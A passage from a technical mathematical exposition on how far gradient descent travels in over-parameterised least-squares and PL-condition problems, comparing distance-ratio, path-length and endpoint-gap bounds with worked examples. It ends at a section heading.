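The first line is the potential bound at the endpoint, where the misfit is zero. The second holds because the predictions must change by exactly ‖r₀‖ to reach the labels, and they change by at most β per unit of distance. Together, the two lines bound the distance ratio by β/ζ, which is 4β/α for the convenient constants and tends to β/α as the step size shrinks.

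The second line uses the bound β along the whole segment from θ₀ to θ\*, so θ\* must lie in the ball. This follows from the convergence proof, which shows that the endpoint θ∞ is a solution no further than R from θ₀. The nearest solution θ\* is at least as close, so θ\* and the segment leading to it are also in the ball. A nearest solution exists because the solution set is not empty and f is continuous.

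Before training begins, the two lines also imply that θ\* is at least ‖r₀‖/β and at most ‖r₀‖/ζ from the starting point. For the product model started at (5, 0), with the convenient constants, these bounds are 0.167 and 1, and the true distance is 0.1998.

The bound on the ratio is close to 1 only if all the singular values are nearly equal throughout the ball. For a larger β/α, the theorem allows gradient descent to end much further from its starting point than θ\* is. How far it can actually end up depends on how tight the constants are.

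### Checking the assumptions at the start

Computing singular values over a whole ball is hard, but with smooth variation it is enough to know them at θ₀. Let σ₀ be the smallest singular value of J(θ₀). Moving a distance R changes J by at most LR, and no singular value can change by more than J does. So α = σ₀ − LR is a valid lower bound on the ball. The theorem needs Rα ≥ 4‖r₀‖, or

R(σ₀ − LR) ≥ 4‖r₀‖.

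The left side is largest at R = σ₀/(2L), where it equals σ₀²/(4L). A suitable ball therefore exists when

σ₀² ≥ 16 L‖r₀‖.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi added a condition of this kind in the 2019 conference version of their paper, with α at most σ₀/2 and β at least twice the largest singular value at the start. For gradient flow, the factor 4 on the right becomes 1, and the condition relaxes to σ₀² > 4L‖r₀‖. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, uses this form and concludes that the parameters never move further than 2‖r₀‖/σ₀ from the start. In the product model started at (s, 0), σ₀ is s and both L and the misfit are 1, so the theorem applies for s ≥ 4 and the gradient-flow version for s > 2.

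The condition compares three quantities: how strongly the predictions respond to the parameters (σ₀), how quickly that response changes (L), and how far the predictions have to move (‖r₀‖). If σ₀² is much larger than L‖r₀‖, J barely changes during training. In this regime, called lazy training, the model behaves almost like its linear approximation at θ₀, for which gradient descent ends exactly at the nearest solution.

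### Small singular values

If the smallest singular value of the Jacobian J is zero at some point, then Jᵀr = 0 for some nonzero vector r. Liu and colleagues observe that one can choose labels that make the residual at that point exactly r. The gradient there is then zero even though the model does not fit the labels exactly, so gradient descent started at that point never moves.

Gradient descent can also converge to such a point from a start with a positive singular value. In the product model, the singular value at (0.1, −0.1) is 0.14. From there, each small enough step shrinks both parameters by the same factor, and they converge to (0, 0), where the Jacobian is zero, the prediction is 0 and the misfit is 1. The nearest solutions, about (1.05, 0.95) and (−0.95, −1.05), are each about 1.42 away from the start. The theorem does not apply because σ₀² is 0.02, which is less than 16L‖r₀‖,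 about 16.

The guarantee is weak when α is positive but small. Dividing α by 10 multiplies both the radius of the ball and the bound on the distance ratio by 10. At the step size 1/(2β²), each step is guaranteed to multiply the squared misfit by at most 1 − α²/(4β²), so about 8(β/α)² steps are enough to reduce the misfit by a factor of e. Dividing α by 10 multiplies this number of steps by 100.

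These are worst-case figures, and a small singular value does harm only if the residual has a component in its direction. The proof applies the inequality g ≥ α‖r_τ‖ only to the residuals that occur during training. A data point that appears twice with the same label makes one singular value zero, so no α > 0 exists. The duplicate is harmless, as in linear regression, and the theorem applies again once it is removed. *SVD-Preconditioned Gradient Descent Method for Solving Nonlinear Least Squares Problems* (2026) proves a more general local result of this type. If a perfect fit exists and J has the same rank everywhere near it, even a rank below n, gradient descent started close enough to it converges to zero loss at a geometric rate.

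Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, found that the Jacobians of typical deep networks have a few large singular values and many small ones. They call the error directions that correspond to the large values the information space and the rest the nuisance space. Training removes errors quickly in the information space and slowly in the nuisance space. In their experiments, most of the label vector lay in the information space, while random label noise fell in the nuisance space.

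A guarantee based on the smallest singular value does not depend on this alignment. Suppose a linear model has singular values 1 and 0.01, and the residual has a component of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Each component requires a move of length 1, so the nearest solution is √2 ≈ 1.41 away, while the bound ‖r₀‖/α is about 100.

### More data

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that adding training data makes their conditions harder to meet. Each new data point adds a row to J. Any vector of n errors can be extended by a zero for the new point, which leaves Jᵀr unchanged. The minimum of ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖, and with it α, therefore falls or stays the same, while the maximum, and with it β, rises or stays the same. If the initial errors have a typical size, the misfit ‖r₀‖ also grows like √n. Both changes enlarge the radius 4‖r₀‖/α, so the conditions on J have to hold over a larger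 region.

How much the guarantee weakens depends on the new data. For a linear model with one input of length 1 and an initial error of 1, α and β are both 1 and the radius is 4. Add a second input of length 1 whose inner product with the first is 0.99, also with an initial error of size 1. The singular values are now 1.41 and 0.1, so β/α rises from 1 to 14, the radius from 4 to 57, and the number of steps guaranteed to reduce the error by a factor of e from 8 to about 1,600. If the second input were perpendicular to the first, β/α would stay at 1 and the radius would rise only to 5.7. The size of the ball doesn't matter in a linear model, because J is the same everywhere, but in a nonlinear model the singular values of J would have to stay between α and β over a region fourteen times as wide.

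For networks with one hidden layer, *Deep learning* gives the corresponding estimates, assuming normally distributed inputs, a smooth activation and trained first-layer weights. With d input features, m hidden units and outputs of a fixed scale, the misfit at a random start is at most of order √n. The smallest singular value is at least of order √d whatever n is, provided that the number of parameters md exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. The constant L is at most of order √(d/m) · (√n + √d). Once n is larger than d, the product L‖r₀‖ can be of order n√(d/m), and the condition that it stay below σ₀²/4 requires

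md ≥ C n²

for some constant C. Twice as much data requires four times as many parameters for this guarantee.

Most of that requirement comes from how J varies near the starting point. Having a positive α at the starting point itself takes far fewer parameters. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves that JJᵀ is well conditioned at a random starting point when the number of weights between the last two hidden layers is about n, up to logarithmic factors. The guaranteed speed can be slow even when the network is wide enough to converge, since *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) shows that convergence rates based on the smallest eigenvalue approach zero as n grows.

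### More data points than parameters

If n is greater than p, no α > 0 exists, because J has n rows but rank at most p, and so some nonzero residual r satisfies Jᵀr = 0. For example, if a model predicts its single parameter θ for every input and is trained on two data points with labels 0 and 1, gradient descent converges to θ = 0.5. The residual there is (0.5, −0.5), and the misfit stays at 0.71 because the two errors cancel in the gradient.

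The phrase "smallest singular value" can mislead in this case, because numerical software lists only p singular values for a matrix with more rows than columns. In the example, the Jacobian J is a constant column of two ones, and its only listed singular value is √2. If that counts as the smallest, the assumptions hold with α = β = √2, but the theorem's conclusion is false. The proof needs ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖ for every vector r of n errors, and this fails for any matrix with more rows than columns, however large its listed singular values are.

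When n ≤ p, α can be positive, and surplus parameters make this more likely. Liu and colleagues calculate that the points where J loses rank generically form a set of dimension n − 1 within the p-dimensional parameter space. In the product model this set is the single point (0, 0), which has dimension 0. They also show that, for an idealised Jacobian whose entries are independent normal random numbers, the expected natural logarithm of (β/α)² is below 2 log(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5. For 1,000 data points, this bound is 18.8 with 1,000 parameters and 5.2 with 10,000. The Jacobian of a real model is not a random matrix of this kind, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

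*Fit without fear* (2021) notes that with fewer parameters than equations there is generically no perfect fit, and so no nearest solution. If there are only slightly too few parameters, a weaker statement about the loss still holds. Liu and colleagues require the PL inequality only at points where the loss is at least some ε > 0, in a sufficiently large ball around the start. Gradient descent then reaches a loss below ε at a geometric rate. They conjecture that many large models behave as if they were over-parameterised until training stops, even if no exact fit exists.

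## How tight the constants are

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's corollary bounds the distance ratio by 4β/α. For a model with β/α = 10, this bound allows gradient descent to finish as much as 40 times as far from its start as the nearest solution is. Most of the factor 4 is an artefact of the proof, but the factor β/α is harder to dismiss because the distance ratio comes arbitrarily close to β/α in some nonlinear models.

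### Where each factor comes from

The general bound on the distance ratio, β/ζ, is β/α divided by λ − ηβ²/2, which is ½ − ¼ = ¼ for the convenient constants. With λ = ½, J can change so much during a step that only half of the expected progress is guaranteed. The term ηβ²/2 accounts for overshooting, and at the largest permitted step size it cancels half of the remaining progress. Smaller steps and a λ near 1 remove both reductions, but training then takes longer.

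To see how much longer, suppose that β = 10α and L‖r₀‖ = α², where L is the constant from the smooth-variation condition. Under that condition, ηβ² can then be at most the smaller of λ and 2(1 − λ). The guaranteed geometric rate gives the step counts below.

| λ | Largest ηβ² | Bound on the distance ratio | Steps that surely cut the misfit by a factor of e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 800 |
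| 0.8 | 0.4 | 16.7 | 625 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 1,110 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 10.2 | 10,100 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 10.02 | 100,100 |

Setting λ = 0.8 improves both columns compared with the convenient choice in the top row. Beyond that, each further halving of the excess over 10 roughly doubles the guaranteed number of steps. These are worst-case guarantees, so a run with large steps may still end close to the nearest solution.

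### What the lower bound proves

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also prove a bound in the other direction. Predictions change by at most β per unit of distance, so every θ in the ball satisfies

‖f(θ) − y‖ + β‖θ − θ₀‖ ≥ ‖r₀‖.

In the limit of small steps, the potential argument gives the matching upper bound for every iterate:

‖f(θ) − y‖ + α‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖.

On a plot of misfit against distance from the starting point, each run must stay between two straight lines. Both lines start at distance 0 and misfit ‖r₀‖. The steeper one reaches zero misfit at distance ‖r₀‖/β, and the shallower one at ‖r₀‖/α.

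Two linear regressions show that runs can follow either line exactly. Let the inputs be the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), so that α = 1 and β = 10, and start at the origin. With labels 0 and 10, the initial misfit is 10 and gradient descent moves a distance of 1 along the second axis to (0, 1, 0), so the misfit falls by 10 per unit of distance. With labels 10 and 0, the initial misfit is again 10, but gradient descent ends at (10, 0, 0), and the misfit falls by only 1 per unit of distance. Bounds that depend only on α, β and ‖r₀‖ therefore cannot narrow the region between the lines.

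The regression with labels 10 and 0 also shows that a theorem using only α, β and the initial misfit can't work with a ball smaller than ‖r₀‖/α. In that regression, ‖r₀‖/α is 10, and no solution lies closer than 10 to the starting point. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi describe this radius as optimal up to a factor of β/α because they compare it with ‖r₀‖/β, a lower bound on the distance to any solution.

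Both examples are linear, so both runs end at the nearest solution and the distance ratio is 1. Neither example shows that the ratio can reach β/α.

### Where linear regression loses the factor

The bound on the ratio multiplies two inequalities:

‖θ∞ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖/α and ‖r₀‖ ≤ βd.

In the earlier three-parameter regression, α = 1 and β = 2, the initial misfit is 2.236, and the nearest solution is 1.414 away. The left-hand inequality gives an upper bound of 2.236 on that distance, 1.58 times the actual value. The right-hand inequality gives an upper bound of 2.828 on the misfit, 1.26 times the actual value. These two factors multiply to 2, which is β/α. The product is β/α in any linear model, because gradient descent ends at the nearest solution and the true ratio of its distance from the start to the shortest possible distance is therefore 1.

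The ratio reaches β/α only if both inequalities are equalities in the same run. Gradient descent would have to travel the whole way in a direction where the predictions respond weakly, while a solution lay nearby in a direction where they respond strongly. This is impossible if the Jacobian is constant, because the gradient would have a component in the strong direction from the first step, but it isn't ruled out if the Jacobian changes.

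### A nonlinear model that approaches β/α

Consider one data point with label 1 and two parameters u and v, with the prediction

f(u, v) = u + b(√(v² + ε²) − ε), where b = √(β² − 1).

The term in v is a rounded version of b|v|, and a smaller ε makes the bend at v = 0 sharper. The Jacobian is [1, bv/√(v² + ε²)]. Its length is 1 at v = 0 and increases towards β as |v| grows, so α = 1 is a lower bound everywhere. Smooth variation holds with L = b/ε.

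Start at (0, 0). The derivative with respect to v is zero there, so v never moves, and gradient descent increases u until it reaches (1, 0), at distance 1. A short move sideways would have raised the prediction much faster. Minimising u² + v² over all the solutions gives the distance to the nearest one:

d = √(1 + 2bε − ε²)/β.

With β = 10, the distance ratio 1/d is 5.8 for ε = 0.1, 9.1 for ε = 0.01 and 9.9 for ε = 0.001. It tends to 10, which is β/α, as ε tends to zero. So if the smooth variation assumption allows an arbitrary L, no proof can replace β/α with anything smaller.

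A tiny change to this starting point changes the result. With ε = 0.01, gradient flow from (0, 0.000001) moves away from v = 0 almost at once, because the slope in v grows with v. It ends only 1.003 times as far from its start as the nearest solution is.

The bad endpoints no longer depend on perfect symmetry if we change the term in v slightly. Let the new term be zero for |v| ≤ 0.001, with a slope that then rises steadily to b at |v| = 0.002 and stays there. From any start (0, v₀) with |v₀| < 0.001, v again never changes, and the distance ratio is between 9.85 and 9.95.

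Both models need a Jacobian that changes very quickly. In the first, L is about 995 when ε = 0.01, while the check at the starting point, σ₀² ≥ 16L‖r₀‖, would require L to be at most 1/16. The theorem still applies because the singular values stay between 1 and 10 everywhere. If a model with one data point passes the check, its singular value can vary by only about 7% over the ball that small steps require, so the ratio is at most 1.15.

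### Bounded variation makes β/α unnecessary

The other version of the theorem assumes that J changes by at most α²/(2β) across the ball. Then the distance ratio does not grow with β/α, although the corollary's bound does.

To see why, write X for the Jacobian at the start and split each step into −ηXᵀr_τ, which lies in the span of the rows of X, and a remainder caused by the change in J. The remainder is at most α²/(2β) · η‖r_τ‖ long. Each full step is at least ηα‖r_τ‖ long, and the whole path is at most 4‖r₀‖/α, so η times the sum of all the misfits is at most 4‖r₀‖/α². The remainders therefore add up to at most

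α²/(2β) · 4‖r₀‖/α² = 2‖r₀‖/β ≤ 2d.

So the endpoint can lie at most 2d from the start in directions perpendicular to the rows of X. Within their span, the move to the endpoint must produce the same change in predictions as the move to the nearest solution. Writing D for the distance from the start to the endpoint, the two moves can differ there by at most (α/(2β))(D + d), since J is almost constant. By Pythagoras,

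D² ≤ (d + (α/(2β))(D + d))² + 4d².

For β/α = 10, this gives D ≤ 2.32d, while the corollary gives 40d. As β/α grows, the bound tends to √5 · d ≈ 2.24d. It is weaker than the corollary only when β/α is very close to 1, and the smaller of the two bounds never exceeds about 4.03d. A large ratio D/d under the theorem's assumptions therefore requires smooth variation with a large L.

### Losses other than least squares

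The potential argument needs little that is specific to squared errors. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi extend it to any differentiable loss with minimum value zero that satisfies two conditions in a ball around the start. The PL condition asks for a gradient that is large whenever the loss is:

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μL(θ).

The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. Papers usually write L for this constant. The ratio κ = M/μ is the condition number of the loss.

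Let ℓ₀ be the loss at the start. If both conditions hold in a ball of radius √(8ℓ₀/μ) and the step size is at most 1/M, the loss shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ημ per step and

√(μ/8) · ‖θ_τ − θ₀‖ + √L(θ_τ) ≤ √ℓ₀.

The square root of the loss plays the part that the misfit played before. The path length is at most √(8ℓ₀/μ).

From this, their corollary concludes that the distance ratio is at most 2M/μ. The theorem already implies something better. The gradient is zero at the nearest solution, so smoothness gives ℓ₀ ≤ Md²/2, and substituting this into the path bound gives

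√(8ℓ₀/μ) ≤ 2√(M/μ) · d.

Gupta and colleagues made this correction, which lowers the bound from 20,000 to 200 when κ = 10,000. With gradient flow the factor of 2 also disappears, because √L(θ) falls by at least √(μ/2) per unit of distance along the path. The path length is therefore at most √(2ℓ₀/μ) ≤ √κ · d.

Least squares fits this scheme with μ = α², because ‖Jᵀr‖² ≥ α²‖r‖² and the loss is ½‖r‖². In a linear model M is β², so √κ is exactly β/α. In a nonlinear model the curvature of the predictions adds to M, by at most L times the largest misfit in the ball. This extra term does not appear in the final ratio of the PL bound, because ‖r₀‖ ≤ βd holds directly and gives 2‖r₀‖/α ≤ 2(β/α)d.

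That is half the headline constant. In the numerical case with β = 10α and L‖r₀‖ = α², the relevant ball has radius 2‖r₀‖/α and the misfit inside it is at most 21‖r₀‖, so M is at most 100α² + 21α² = 121α². With steps of 1/(121α²), the bound on the ratio is 20, and about 242 steps are enough to cut the misfit by a factor of e. The convenient constants gave a bound of 40 and 800 steps. The same calculation shows that whenever β/α is at least 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, every step size permitted by the smooth-variation version is below 1/M, so the 4 in its corollary can be replaced by 2.

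The gap in the ball's radius is also a factor of 2. The one-parameter loss ½μθ² has its only minimum at distance √(2ℓ₀/μ) from any starting point with loss ℓ₀, so no theorem that relies only on μ and ℓ₀ can use a smaller radius. The radius for gradient flow equals this lower bound, and the radius for gradient descent, √(8ℓ₀/μ), is twice as large.

*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) uses the gradient-flow bound and identifies another source of slack. A PL loss exceeds its minimum by at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the solution set. This bound may also hold with a larger constant ν in place of μ. Distance estimates based on ν are then sharper, though the guaranteed convergence rate still depends on μ. For convex losses, ν is at most 4μ.

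### How long the path can be

Under the PL condition, the path of gradient descent is at most 2√κ · d long. To test whether paths can be that long, Gupta and colleagues built a loss that is a sum of identical one-variable functions. Each is quadratic near zero and flattens out further away, so it is not convex but still satisfies the PL condition. They staggered the starting values so that one coordinate after another drops to nearly zero while the others hardly move. The path follows the edges of a cube, as in the linear examples, and its length is about √p/2 times the diagonal, where p is the number of parameters.

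Flattening the functions enough to hold back many coordinates raises κ. The final result is that for some PL losses gradient flow travels at least

min( √p/(6 log p), κ^¼/(6 log κ) ) · d.

No path can be shorter than d, so the lower bound adds information only when κ exceeds about 170 million. The constants are loose. When Gupta and colleagues simulated gradient descent on the same construction, the path length was about 3κ^¼/log κ times d. For κ equal to a million, that is about 7d, while the upper bound for gradient flow is 1,000d. They left open whether the right order is κ^¼ or √κ.

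For conditions that hold only in a ball around the start, the two-parameter model f(u, v) shows that √κ is right. Set ε = 2/b and use the squared loss. The PL constant is 1. In the ball of radius 1 around the start, which is the ball that the gradient-flow bound needs, every second derivative of the loss in any direction is at most β² in size. So κ is at most β². Gradient flow from (0, 0) runs straight to (1, 0), a path of length 1, and the nearest solution is at distance

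d = √(5 − ε²)/β.

The path is therefore more than β/√5 times as long as d, or at least 0.447√κ · d. For β = 10, it is 4.49 times as long as d, and the upper bound is 10 times. Under local conditions, only the constant is still unknown, and it lies between 0.447 and 1. The same numbers hold for the distance ratio because the path is straight. Gupta and colleagues require their losses to meet the smoothness condition everywhere. This model does not meet it on the whole plane, so it does not settle their question.

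Stronger assumptions about the loss give tighter bounds on path length. For quadratic losses, the path of gradient flow satisfies the √(log κ) bound and is also at most √k · d long, where k is the number of nonzero curvatures. The cube-edge paths described earlier nearly reach this second bound. Even for quadratic losses, the condition number can overstate how long the path can be. When the nonzero curvatures take only two distinct values, Gupta and colleagues' bound is 2d for any κ. Using gradient descent with step sizes up to 1/M instead of gradient flow adds at most d to the bound.

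Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least μ in every direction, lie between quadratics and PL losses. The best general upper bound for them is still √κ, but Gupta and colleagues found no lower bound that grows like a power of κ and suspect that √κ is loose. They proved a bound of (2 + log κ) · d for gradient flow in the special case of sums of one-variable strongly convex functions whose curvature never decreases from left to right.

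### Newer results concern speed more than length

Under the PL condition, the lower bound on the number of steps is firmer than the one on path length. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) proves that any method using only gradients needs on the order of κ log(1/δ) gradient evaluations to bring some PL loss within δ of its minimum. Gradient descent achieves this order, so momentum cannot improve the order in the worst case, although it does for strongly convex losses. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) extends such limits to a wider family of conditions, using losses whose coordinates a gradient method can discover only one after another.

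Hong and Ling (2026), in *Multi-Step Performance Estimation for Gradient Descent under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition*, proved a faster guaranteed convergence rate for gradient descent with fixed step sizes below 2/M. They bounded the loss over several steps together by treating the search for the worst case as an optimisation problem, which gave a better rate than repeating the best one-step estimate from the same method. The better rate does not by itself imply a shorter path. It is a valid upper bound but may not be the true worst case, because there is not yet an exact test for whether a list of loss values and gradients could come from a smooth PL function.

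Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, shows most clearly that fast convergence does not guarantee a short path. Ryu (2026), in *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer*, studied its continuous-time version on a convex function of two variables, with proofs produced by an internal OpenAI model. The trajectory converges to the only minimum, but it keeps circling, and its sideways speed falls no faster than a multiple of 1/(t log t). The integral of 1/(t log t) diverges, so the path is infinitely long. Gradient flow on the same function follows a finite path and reaches the minimum in finite time.

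The function's gradient changes at an unbounded rate near the minimum, so κ is infinite and the bounds above don't apply to this example. The accelerated flow also has a finite path on pure quadratics. For strongly convex, twice-differentiable losses, Gupta and colleagues bound the path of Polyak's heavy-ball method, another form of momentum, by √κ · d.

The table collects the constants, with lengths and distances as multiples of d unless it gives another unit.

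| Setting | Quantity | Constant | Tight? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | Distance ratio | 1 | Exact |
| Least squares, smooth variation, small steps | Distance ratio | β/α | Yes, the two-parameter model comes arbitrarily close |
| Least squares, smooth variation, largest permitted steps | Distance ratio and path length | 4β/α | No, 2β/α holds when β/α ≥ 2.41 |
| Least squares, bounded variation | Distance ratio | 4β/α in the corollary | No, the ratio never exceeds about 4.03 |
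| Least squares, small steps | Radius of the ball | ‖r₀‖/α (absolute distance) | Yes |
| PL condition, gradient descent | Distance ratio | 2κ in the corollary, improved to 2√κ | 2κ is not; √κ is the right order for local conditions |
| PL condition, gradient flow | Path length | √κ | Right order for local conditions; open for conditions on the whole space |
| PL condition, gradient descent | Radius of the ball | √(8ℓ₀/μ) (absolute distance) | Within a factor of 2 |
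| Strongly convex loss, gradient flow | Path length | √κ | Open |
| Quadratic loss, gradient flow | Path length | The smaller of √k and 1 + 2.5√(log κ) | Right order, constants not sharp |

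## How far the endpoint lies from the nearest solution itself

Even when the distance ratio is small, the endpoint can be far from the nearest solution. But in a smooth model whose Jacobian keeps full rank, the gap between them is usually much smaller than the ratio bounds allow. For starting points close to S, the gap is proportional to d², so halving the distance to S cuts the gap to about a quarter.

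### Two runs of the product model

In the product model with label 1, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. For a run from (3, 0), the constant is 9. The endpoint also satisfies ab = 1, so a⁴ − 9a² − 1 = 0 determines it. The solution nearest to (3, 0) minimises the squared distance (a − 3)² + 1/a², so it satisfies a³(a − 3) = 1. The table compares this run with one from (2, −1.9).

| | Start (3, 0) | Start (2, −1.9) |
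| --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoint | (3.018, 0.331) | (1.102, 0.908) |
| Nearest solution | (3.036, 0.329) | (2.402, 0.416) |
| Distance d to the nearest solution | 0.331 | 2.351 |
| Distance ratio | 1.0014 | 1.254 |
| Endpoint gap | 0.018 | 1.390 |
| Gap as a share of d | 5.3% | 59% |

For the first run, the smallest ball that satisfies the small-step version of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem has radius 0.382. Inside it, the singular value of J lies between 2.618 and 3.382, so the β/α bound allows a ratio of up to 1.29. On a flat S, that ratio would allow a gap of 0.82d, about fifteen times the actual gap.

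The second run starts with a prediction of −3.8. The quickest way to raise it is to shrink both parameters, so the path heads towards the origin, where J is zero. It crosses the a-axis at about (0.62, 0), where the singular value of J is 0.62, compared with 2.76 at the start. Then both parameters grow until their product is 1. The direct route to the nearest solution instead increases a slightly and moves b from −1.9 to 0.42.

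The ratio is slightly larger for starting points closer to the diagonal b = −a. As the start approaches (2, −2), the endpoint approaches (1, 1) and the ratio approaches √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. As the start approaches a diagonal point (s, −s), the ratio approaches √((2s² + 2)/(s² + 2)), which is below √2 for every s. Starting points exactly on the diagonal, like (0.1, −0.1), never reach a solution.

### What makes the two points differ

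The segment from θ₀ to θ\* meets S at a right angle, so θ\* − θ₀ is a linear combination of the rows of J(θ\*). Each small training step is a linear combination of the rows of J at the current point. In linear regression J is constant, and training ends at θ\*. If the span of the rows changes as θ moves, the steps can add up to a drift along S.

Gradient flow can end exactly at the nearest solution even when S is curved. For example, if the prediction is a² + b² and the label is 1, S is the unit circle. The Jacobian [2a 2b] points directly away from the origin, so gradient flow from any point except the origin moves along a straight ray to the nearest point on the circle.

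Gradient flow can also miss the nearest solution when S is flat. For example, if the prediction is b/a with a positive and the label is 1, the solutions lie on the straight line b = a. The Jacobian [−b/a² 1/a] is always perpendicular to the vector (a, b), so gradient flow moves along a circle around the origin. From (1, 0) it ends at about (0.707, 0.707), while the nearest solution is (0.5, 0.5). The endpoint is 1.08 times as far from the start as the nearest solution is, and the two points are 0.41d apart.

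### The map from start to endpoint

Let Φ(θ) be the point to which gradient flow converges from θ. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, computed the derivatives of Φ at points of S. They assumed that the loss has three continuous derivatives, that S is a smooth surface, that the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to S, and that gradient flow converges to S from nearby points. For squared loss, S is smooth and the loss has this curvature if J has rank n at every solution.

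Under these assumptions, the derivative of Φ at a point of S is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space, the set of directions that run along S. If the starting point moves slightly along S, the endpoint moves with it, but a slight move at a right angle to S leaves the endpoint unchanged to first order.

The proof treats the two kinds of direction separately. Φ leaves every solution fixed, so differentiating along a curve inside S shows that tangent vectors map to themselves. For the perpendicular directions, the proof uses the fact that every point on a gradient path has the same endpoint. Φ therefore does not change in the direction of the gradient:

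∂Φ(θ) ∇L(θ) = 0.

At a small displacement εw from a solution, the gradient is approximately εHw, where H = JᵀJ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. H is invertible on the perpendicular directions, so for each of these directions there is a nearby point where the gradient points that way, up to an error that vanishes as ε → 0. Since Φ has continuous derivatives, ∂Φ at the solution must send every perpendicular direction to zero.

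The size of the gap follows from a Taylor expansion. Write θ₀ = θ\* + ν, where ν has length d and is perpendicular to S because θ\* is the nearest solution. Then

θ∞ = Φ(θ\* + ν) = θ\* + ∂Φ(θ\*)ν + ½ ∂²Φ(θ\*)[ν, ν] + smaller terms.

The first-order term is zero, so the gap is of order d². This is sharper than Azizan and colleagues' result that the gap shrinks faster than d.

The gradient-flow runs below illustrate the pattern in the product model. They all start on the line perpendicular to S at (2, 0.5), on the side facing the origin, so (2, 0.5) is the nearest solution to every starting point.

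| Distance d | Endpoint gap | Gap as a share of d | Distance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.0345 | 8.6% | 1.0041 |
| 0.2 | 0.0086 | 4.3% | 1.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 2.1% | 1.0002 |

Halving d divides the gap by four and the ratio's excess over 1 by about four. At d = 0.1, the ratio is very close to 1, but the gap is still 2% of d.

### The geometric picture

Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, proved that if a smooth loss satisfies the PL condition everywhere, the starting points that lead to any one endpoint form a smooth surface. The surface's dimension, p minus the dimension of S, is usually n. The surface crosses S at a right angle because ∂Φ sends exactly the directions perpendicular to S to zero.

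The starting points near S that share a particular nearest solution also form a set of dimension n that crosses S at a right angle, but this set is flat. *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions* (2019) proves that close enough to a smooth S, the nearest solution is unique and varies smoothly with the starting point. The gap between the endpoint and the nearest solution comes from the separation between a curved surface and the flat one that touches it, which grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact.

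In the product model, the curved sets are the hyperbolas on which a² − b² is constant, and the flat ones are straight lines. The PL condition fails at the origin, which is a stationary point with positive loss, but the same description holds near the model's solutions. Boumal and colleagues also show that S must be connected if the condition holds everywhere, and here S is the curve ab = 1, which has two branches.

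With one data point, the leading term of the gap is ½κd², where κ is the curvature at θ\* of the gradient path through θ\* (1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the path there). For the run from (3, 0), κ is 0.320 and the formula gives a gap of 0.01756, compared with an actual gap of 0.01761.

With several data points, the gap depends on the singular values of J. Li and colleagues give the second derivative of Φ in closed form. For squared loss it depends on the terms νᵢνⱼ/(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), where νᵢ is the component of ν along the i-th singular direction of J(θ\*) and σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. If ν points along a single singular direction with singular value σ, the gap is proportional to d²/σ for given second derivatives of the predictions. The gap is therefore larger when the displacement is in a direction that changes the predictions only weakly.

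The result extends to gradient descent with small, fixed steps. In this case, the smoothness of Φ comes from a 1983 theorem by Falconer, which Boumal and colleagues describe. The theorem applies to repeating any smooth map that leaves the points of S fixed and contracts the space around them towards S, and one step of gradient descent is such a map if the step size is small enough. The gap is again of order d², with a coefficient that depends on the step size.

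### A bound with explicit constants

The expansion holds for small d but does not specify how small. The constants of the general theorem provide an explicit condition. Suppose that the singular values of J lie between α and β in the ball of radius ‖r₀‖/α around θ₀, and that J changes by at most L per unit of distance there. If Ld(3 + β/α) ≤ α, then gradient flow satisfies

gap ≤ (β/α)² · (Ld/α) · d.

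The factor Ld/α is the ratio of the most that J can change over a distance d to J's smallest singular value. When L = 0, as in linear regression, the bound gives a gap of zero.

The main step is to bound the drift in directions tangent to S at the endpoint, which are the null directions of J(θ∞). The vector J(θ∞)ᵀr has no component in these directions. The velocity of gradient flow, −J(θ)ᵀr, can therefore have a component there of at most L‖θ − θ∞‖·‖r‖. The remaining path is at most ‖r‖/α long, so this is at most L‖r‖²/α. Since ‖r‖² falls at a rate of at least 2α²‖r‖², its integral over the whole run is at most ‖r₀‖²/(2α²). The total drift is then at most

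L‖r₀‖²/(2α³) ≤ Lβ²d²/(2α³).

Turning this into a bound on the gap requires two corrections, because the segment from θ₀ to θ\* is perpendicular to S at θ\* rather than at θ∞, and because S may curve between the two points. If Ld(3 + β/α) ≤ α, the corrections at most double the bound.

When the product model starts at (3, 0), the condition holds because the left side is 1.42 and the right side is 2.62. The bound on the gap is 0.21d, four times the actual value of 0.053d. The condition cannot hold when the model starts at (2, −1.9) because, as with (2, 0), no ball satisfies the assumptions on J.

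### Where J loses rank

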